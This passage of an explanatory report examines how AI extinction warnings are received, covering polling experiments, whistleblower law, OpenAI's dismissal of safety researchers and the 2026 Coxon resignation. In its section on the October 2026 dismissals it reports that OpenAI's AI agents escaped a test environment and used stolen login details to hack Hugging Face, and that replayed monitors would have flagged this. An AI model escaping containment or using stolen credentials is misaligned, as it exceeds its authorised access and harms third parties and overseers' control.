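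The clearest rise was in Britain, where YouGov (2023), after six years of tracking, found a 10-point increase in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov linked the increase to the CAIS statement, but also to ChatGPT, which had come out the previous November and which many people had tried themselves.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The most common objection to the statement was that it would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An opinion piece in the science magazine *Undark* argued that AI companies had a motive to call attention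 to a hypothetical threat, since doing so requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this objection that concerns public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style the same across topics.

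Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the average effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and without the correction, three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

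| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about 7% of the scale's length. If the objection were right, the other three rows would be negative, but only one is, at −0.42. That result just missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

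This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about deepfakes or lost jobs, at least immediately afterwards. It is weaker evidence about politics, where the objection is stronger because time is limited. A committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend that morning on discrimination, whereas a survey participant can rate every danger highly. Nobody has run a comparable test on the agendas of legislatures or the budgets of regulators.

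### Stories and expert information for legislators

Researchers have studied politicians' views of AI less than the public's, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) points out. The main experiment on how to get politicians' attention, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank, and it presented AI as an issue of either international competition or ethics.

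Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar for legislators that December, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the plain description, and stories raised it by 34%. Expert information and stories were about equally effective, as were the competitive and ethical versions. The percentages are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain description, 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to a story.

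Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) points out that this is a problem, because the legislatures that know least may also have the least capacity to learn.

This result does not show that vague warnings work as well as evidence. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The story named a person and described a documented event, so it was at least as easy to check as many fact sheets. Clicking a link also shows only that a message attracted attention. Schiff and Schiff did not test whether legislators believed the message or voted differently, and the sender was a think tank, not an insider. Someone with a nonspecific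 warning would do better to attach it to a real case, which does not have to come from inside the company.

### Experiments since 2025

No experiment appears to have randomly varied how specific an AI warning is, or whether an insider or an outsider gives it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied whether 2,142 Americans read that AI was good or bad for the environment. Neither design can show how people respond to a resignation letter that offers no evidence, so the best guide is still the older research on witnesses, forecasters and trusted names.

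A study from March 2026 measured the effect of a much longer message. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

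Kestin and Soares found that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The study had no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. People who attend a talk with that title are also unusual, as the high starting figure shows, and some may have felt they ought to move towards the speaker's view. The event offered an hour of argument, so a short warning with no reasons would probably have moved the same audience less.

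The effect depended heavily on what people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised it, and 2 lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts became more sceptical, but the overall pattern is what one would expect from Bayes' theorem, because an argument someone has already taken into account should not change their estimate again.

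## What AI company employees may disclose and what it costs them

Even people who already know the arguments about AI risk can learn something new from an employee of an AI company, such as a test result or a decision that only the company knows about. Employees who warn the public often leave out such details, and their reasons affect how much a listener should believe the warning.

### Reasons for leaving out the details

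A confidentiality contract forbids staff to reveal a company's private information, usually even after they leave. It may still let them state a general conclusion, so a well-informed employee who obeys it will sound vague. A *nondisparagement agreement* forbids current or former employees to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Someone who obeys it will say nothing about the company, or will talk only about "the industry".

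Staff at AI companies often receive much of their pay as equity that *vests*, or becomes theirs, over several years. Someone who resigns usually loses the unvested part whatever they say afterwards, so the risk of losing it explains a current employee's caution better than a former one's. Both may worry about their next job, since an employer might hire someone who once voiced a general fear about AI but not someone who published internal files. Career prospects can also be a reason to warn, because campaign groups may welcome a critic.

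Describing an incident often identifies whoever made the mistake, so loyalty to colleagues discourages detail as well. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, wrote that the company was not taking enough care, but that his former colleagues are "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Other insiders fear that details would help criminals, as Anthropic feared with the software flaws that Claude Mythos found.

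All these reasons could apply to someone with strong evidence. A less creditable reason for being vague is that nobody can prove a vague claim wrong, which appeals most to people whose evidence is weak. Listeners can partly tell the two cases apart by what the insider leaves out. Contracts, loyalty and the risk of misuse explain why an insider withholds documents, but they seldom explain why the insider won't give a probability or a date, or say what would change their mind, because a personal forecast usually reveals no secret.

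A vague warning is also easier to judge if readers know whether the speaker has said what stops them from giving details, shown the contract, or taken the details to someone entitled to see them. A former employee can ask the company for permission to discuss a particular matter. A refusal shows that the restriction is real, but not that the matter is serious, since companies have ordinary trade secrets to protect.

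Suppose half of the insiders who warn have strong evidence and half have none, and those with none are always vague. If strict contracts keep 80% of the insiders with strong evidence vague too, a vague warning has a 44% chance of coming from someone with strong evidence. If the company lifts the contracts and only 20% of that group stay vague, the chance falls to 17%. A company that wants the public to discount vague critics therefore has a reason to let its employees be specific.

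### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose vested equity. Vox later reported that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to decide.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). This was an unusually strong costly signal because, while people may resign for several reasons, he was prepared to lose the money specifically to keep his right to criticise the company.

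After refusing, he still had a duty to keep OpenAI's secrets confidential. He said he had lost trust in the leadership to handle very advanced AI responsibly, a judgement outsiders could not check. Reporters could, however, read and quote the exit agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Within about a week of Vox's first report, OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from the nondisparagement terms, except where the terms bound both sides.

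The checkable claim about a contract had a quick effect that the general claim about responsibility did not. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of a checkable claim, because deleting a clause is much easier than changing how a company develops AI, and the clause threatened the pay of staff OpenAI needed to keep. The episode also showed that the earlier silence of former employees had been poor evidence that they were satisfied.

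In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

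1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

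The first and third principles would mostly produce more nonspecific warnings, because they let employees criticise their company but not reveal its secrets. The second would get the details to someone who could check them. Companies have most reason to resist the fourth, since an employee might decide too early that the other routes had failed. But without it, a company could ignore a serious complaint and still rely on its contracts to keep the evidence private.

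### What the law protects

No single US law protects whistleblowers in every industry. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from federal employees. Federal protection for private employees generally depends on the type of wrongdoing they report, which is why Frances Haugen's lawyers framed her complaints about Facebook as claims that it had misled investors.

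California's SB 53, an AI law in force since January 2026, goes further for employees of companies that develop the most powerful models. The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | What an employee may report | To whom | A concern left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as misleading investors | Usually the responsible agency, sometimes the employer | Most dangers from AI that break no law |
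| California's general law | A suspected breach of any law | Government, or a manager or colleague able to act | A lawful but dangerous project |
| SB 53, all employees | A suspected breach of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The same recipients | A risk the company has described honestly |
| SB 53, staff responsible for safety incidents | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague able to act | Harm below the law's threshold |
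| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | A suspected breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited cases | Fear of an AI race in which every company obeys the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger | Government or the employer | A general belief that AI is advancing too fast |

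SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, explains that a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model whose wrong medical advice might kill 200 people in separate cases would not qualify. Neither would one that helped a human hacker cause $5 billion in damage, because a person would be directing the attack.

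An employee also has to judge whether a danger that has never occurred would be large enough for California's law to cover. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, and points out that New York's law can cover significant harm to even one person. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that too few people are allowed to report catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably allowed to, but expects that courts may have to decide. California's law doesn't cover contractors, who often test models for AI companies.

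Under California's SB 53, developers may not use a contract, including an exit agreement, to prevent covered staff from making the reports the law protects, according to the text published by FindLaw. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who reported and quarterly updates to the board. This meets part of the second demand in *A Right to Warn*. Employees who win a case under the law can recover their legal fees, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

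The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive also covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members, which matters because couples often both work in the industry. It protects people who go public if, for example, an authority has failed to act or the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public interest. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report a company for not doing this. But the directive may be of little use to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

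Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it had not become law by early December 2026. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The proposal would have no 50-casualty threshold, and the version in the defence bill would cover contractors.

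Even that bill requires a "specific" danger. The American rules tend to protect an employee who privately gives an official a detailed account, and offer little protection to one who tells the public that a company is reckless. This makes sense if the aim is to have someone check the facts, and it discourages careless accusations. But it also means that most of the insider warnings the public hears are the kind with the least legal protection and the least detail.

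### The dismissals of October 2026

Disclosure to an independent expert falls between telling an official and telling the public. Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in a dispute about this kind of disclosure. The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

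On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specific reasons. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

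The three replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to the press and said they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Their individual accounts differ:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its policies while the investigation went on.
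- **Balesni** had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that senior people knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

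Later reports said OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) said the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may have made the company less tolerant of informal sharing. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who work with sensitive information also use them for security, but they make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained.

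OpenAI's accusation is itself nonspecific, since it names no document or recipient. The researchers' letter is easier to check. IT records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, and the executive would know whether she reported the message. Korbak's managers could say what they had told him about METR. OpenAI holds much of this evidence and may have legal reasons for not publishing it, but an independent investigator could examine it in confidence. Until someone does, outsiders have little basis to decide who is right.

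Even if the researchers broke a rule, the dismissals may discourage others. Wang wrote that colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". But OpenAI had tolerated some general criticism. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so the company could have punished many other people if merely expressing concern were the offense. Staff could reasonably conclude that general statements are safe and detailed conversations with experts are not, which would make future warnings vaguer.

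US law probably doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that did and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A rule that let staff send confidential designs to any organisation they trusted would be hard to limit. The three asked OpenAI for something narrower, a clear statement of how employees may work with such groups.

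Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and asked for answers by 13 November.

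The lawmakers also cited a report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the incident, and that they had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That result supports the two employees' warning because it suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to intervene.

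SB 53 probably would not have protected those two employees. Their concern was specific and the break-in was a cyberattack by AI agents, but they would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. LawAI also points out that the law does not protect people who only warn that a safety incident might happen, even if they use internal channels.

### Checking the details without publishing them

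Regulators can examine evidence that employees are not allowed to publish. In the autumn of 2026, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee who knows where the relevant records are can save such an inquiry months of work. However, LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that state agencies need more technical expertise. Reports may also stay confidential, and a warning that a regulator confirms but cannot disclose does not help the public decide what to believe.

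Confidential testimony to Congress has the same weakness. Ron Wyden and the rest of the Senate Intelligence Committee knew about the bulk collection of phone records, but secrecy rules kept what they knew from settling the public argument. AI companies' trade secrets are not classified, so a committee could more easily publish a conclusion while leaving out the designs behind it. Casar and his colleagues could not force OpenAI to answer in October because they were in the minority. Their party takes control of both houses in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expected hearings and subpoenas in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026).

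Assessors who work inside a company can combine access with expertise. METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and critics said OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. METR still published a detailed report in late August. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and Anthropic made a similar announcement.

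In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

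A narrow redaction may do little harm. If METR wrote that a company had failed to monitor a model during a named test, and the company removed the test's name, readers would still learn about the failure. A delay could matter more, because a finding that a model is unsafe to release is much less useful after its release. The agreed scope may also exclude the subject an employee is worried about. The comparison with bank examiners is generous to METR, which needs the company's agreement to be there, while a government can compel a bank to admit its examiners.

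Employees may be safer approaching an assessor embedded in the company than an outside auditor, whose sudden interest can give the source away. An embedded assessor who makes nine routine inquiries a month can add a tenth after a tip, and managers who suspect a tip will find it harder to tell which inquiry it prompted. This protection depends on the company letting staff talk to assessors freely, and Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he talked to them. The assessors themselves have little legal protection, because SB 53 does not protect evaluation firms from retaliation if they report a danger or help a government investigation.

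## The AI resignations of 2026 and Jacob Coxon's warning

Regulators and embedded assessors can examine details that employees may not publish. Most people never see them, and learn what AI company staff think from resignation letters and open statements. Between May 2024 and September 2026, four of these made broadly similar complaints, but the last drew far more attention than the others.

### Four warnings and their reception

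Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He later joined Anthropic.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and said he hoped to study poetry. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma gave no example of anyone doing so. His footnote on the crises cited a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism", according to Gizmodo.

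On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the most advanced AI work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, gave up nothing by signing, unlike the biologists of 1974.

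Reported signature counts differ mainly because the list kept growing. The copy in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* gave roughly 1,400 in September. Anthropic and OpenAI staff made up about three-quarters of the first 1,134. The signatories included recruiters and salespeople, who may learn little from their jobs about whether anyone can control a model.

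Jacob Coxon had also signed. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September, the 27-year-old announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Warning | Central claim | Reported reach | Response in Washington |
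|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI put products before safety | 6.1 million views | No immediate response from both parties |
| Sharma, February 2026 | The world is in peril from many crises | About 1 million views | AI risk hardly registered |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | The world lacks the tools to slow AI development | 1,134 signatures on the first day | Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed slowing down with White House officials |
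| Coxon, September 2026 | AI companies are racing towards something that could kill everyone | 169 million views in five days | Statements from both parties within about two days |

The view counts for Leike and Sharma come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the count for Coxon comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post. Coxon's first post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. Some news reports counted each view as a different person, but one person can view a post several times, and viewing it does not imply agreement. Coxon's post had 790,000 likes, or about one for every 214 views.

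Lichtenberg described Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's and doubted that the argument explained the difference in reach. But the wording differed in ways that could matter. Leike complained about a company's priorities and Sharma about the state of the world, while Coxon named a harm that anyone can picture and said it might happen within a few years.

Timing can't be the whole explanation either. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that in the week Sharma resigned, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic in a post about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. The post got 56 million views in 36 hours. So alarming posts about AI had a large audience in February, but Sharma's letter didn't reach it.

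### What outsiders could check in Coxon's posts

Coxon's claims ranged from facts about his own career to forecasts about technology that did not yet exist.

| What Coxon wrote | Who could check it | What outsiders learned within days |
|---|---|---|
| He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | His employers and colleagues | By his own account, he had spent only about four months of that at Anthropic |
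| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Anyone able to survey them anonymously | Senior Anthropic researchers said publicly that they believed something close to this |
| Executives voice more fear in private than to the press | People who heard them | A colleague wrote that senior staff were the most concerned, but named no conversation |
| AI systems will "soon" be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight | Anyone, if it happens, though "soon" sets no deadline | AI agents had broken into real companies that summer |
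| Neither company is acting responsibly | Nobody, without an agreed standard of responsibility | Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead |

The last row comes from an interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), in which Coxon said he was worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mainly a judgement about taking part in the race at all, not a claim that he had seen Anthropic break its safety rules.

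Of Coxon's claims, the one about executives would be the easiest to check against documents. An investigator could compare what executives wrote internally with what they told reporters, as readers of Facebook's files could. Coxon named no executive, and at least one had already stated his fears publicly. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

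Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that had not yet vested, although many headlines reported simply that he gave up his shares. He told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests and that he left two months short of that. He still held equity in OpenAI. Accounts of how long he worked at Anthropic conflict. Paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most, while Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, found reports ranging from six weeks to four months. He must have worked there for at least six weeks, because the staff letter listed him as an Anthropic employee on 28 July. In every account he left before any shares vested, but if he joined in July, he left about four months too early to receive any, not the two months he told Axios.

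Leaving was still a costly signal. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and Coxon could have waited to collect his equity before speaking. But he would have lost his unvested shares even if he had resigned quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was a clearer signal, because he could have protected his equity by agreeing to keep quiet.

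Goertzel, an AI researcher hostile to the warning, argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked on it. He reported that Coxon had earlier held a fellowship and a scholarship linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members often rank AI among the most serious dangers. He conceded that he could not confirm the scholarship's amount from public records. Paddo adds that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, so Coxon had clearly planned the announcement.

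Planning a warning doesn't make it less sincere. It would matter more if Coxon had feared AI all along, because his warning would then be less informative than that of Geoffrey Hinton, who had changed his mind about the technology.

### Colleagues who agreed with him

Unusually, senior employees still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who led research there on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening in the "next decade" at over 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's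 account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger's figure covers a longer period than the claim he was endorsing. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger said "more than" 10% and may well expect the risk to be uneven, but newspapers that put the two statements side by side were combining forecasts for different periods.

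The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger had given a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the chance far lower. His job also makes him unrepresentative, since people usually choose to work on alignment because they already think AI is dangerous. Colleagues who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post, particularly weeks before a share sale.

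The replies were still good evidence for the part of the warning about belief. After 8 September it was harder for a sceptic to suppose that Anthropic's staff talked about extinction only to impress investors, at least in the case of Hubinger, who had told investors that the company had no plan for its most serious problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that critics still called his post either a blunder or a calculated use of fear.

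The replies added less evidence about the danger itself, because researchers' estimates had been public for years. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on extinction or something similarly severe. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had also worked at the same company and seen many of the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people.

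Paddo attributed the posts' reach to the replies, because they turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure. That is plausible, but the posts passed 100 million views overnight, and nobody has published figures on how fast they were spreading before Hubinger replied. A post that is already spreading quickly is also more likely to get a reply from a senior colleague.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay on pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting model training. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy, and could endorse the warning without accepting any limit he had not chosen himself.

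### The complaint that he offered no proof

Several journalists thought the warning was too vague to be useful. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon supplied no emails or screenshots, named no project that regulators could stop and described no occasion when managers ignored a warning sign. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that it would lead to bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

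The complaint is fair as a description of the posts. Concluding that Coxon was hiding something is less fair, because he seems to have been reporting a general judgement, and a confidentiality contract might have kept him from publishing any documents he had. He could still have given a probability. Forlini also wrote that Coxon suggested no legislation, but Coxon's remark about a temporary ban came fairly close to doing so.

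Forlini partly defended Coxon's vagueness, arguing that it may have made it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove anything either. Hubinger, Marks and Benton did speak within about a day, and Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team said in her personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. But Hubinger and Steele had both signed the July letter, so this was not their first opportunity to speak. The replies also had the same weakness as Coxon's warning, because his colleagues stated their beliefs without releasing any test results.

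Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said members of Congress should know about them, because these researchers have seen models that the public has not. This is the usual reason to listen to insiders, and it is strongest for claims about what unreleased models can do. Seeing a model a few weeks early gives much less insight into whether one built in 2030 will escape human control.

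In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport tried to make the alarm more specific by attributing the danger to one kind of system, an AI agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision. He doubted that such agents could become superintelligent, but thought they could do great harm and that companies could stop developing them with almost no loss of revenue. Legislators could debate that proposal in detail. However, it reflects Newport's guess at what Hubinger meant, and a rule against today's risky agents might not cover the future systems that worried Coxon.

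The Pentagon rejected the warning. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told an industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the harm. He offered no more evidence for this than Coxon had offered for his warning. Michael was not neutral, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

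David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, took the opposite approach and demanded that Anthropic postpone its share sale until someone had investigated "the claims of the whistleblower". Coxon had said little that investigators could check. They could have asked which executives expressed fear in private, but they could not have established before the sale whether AI would kill everyone by 2030.

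### What the polls recorded

Repeated poll questions give the best evidence of a change in Americans' opinions, and the answers changed very little. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. But the poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two polls of that size is about 4, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

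Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The pollsters described this as little changed since March. Those six months included the announcement of Claude Mythos, the summer's break-ins by AI agents and Coxon's posts, which together seem to have had little net effect on the answer. But the question was about daily life, and someone could start to fear extinction in 2030 without expecting AI to harm their daily life in the meantime.

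In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The gap between this and the 45% who told YouGov in the spring that they were concerned about AI ending the human race doesn't show that concern rose, because the questions are too different to compare. A person can worry that AI could "potentially threaten" survival without worrying that it will end humanity. The two companies may also reach different kinds of people. By YouGov's measure, nearly half the public was already concerned about AI ending the human race in April 2023.

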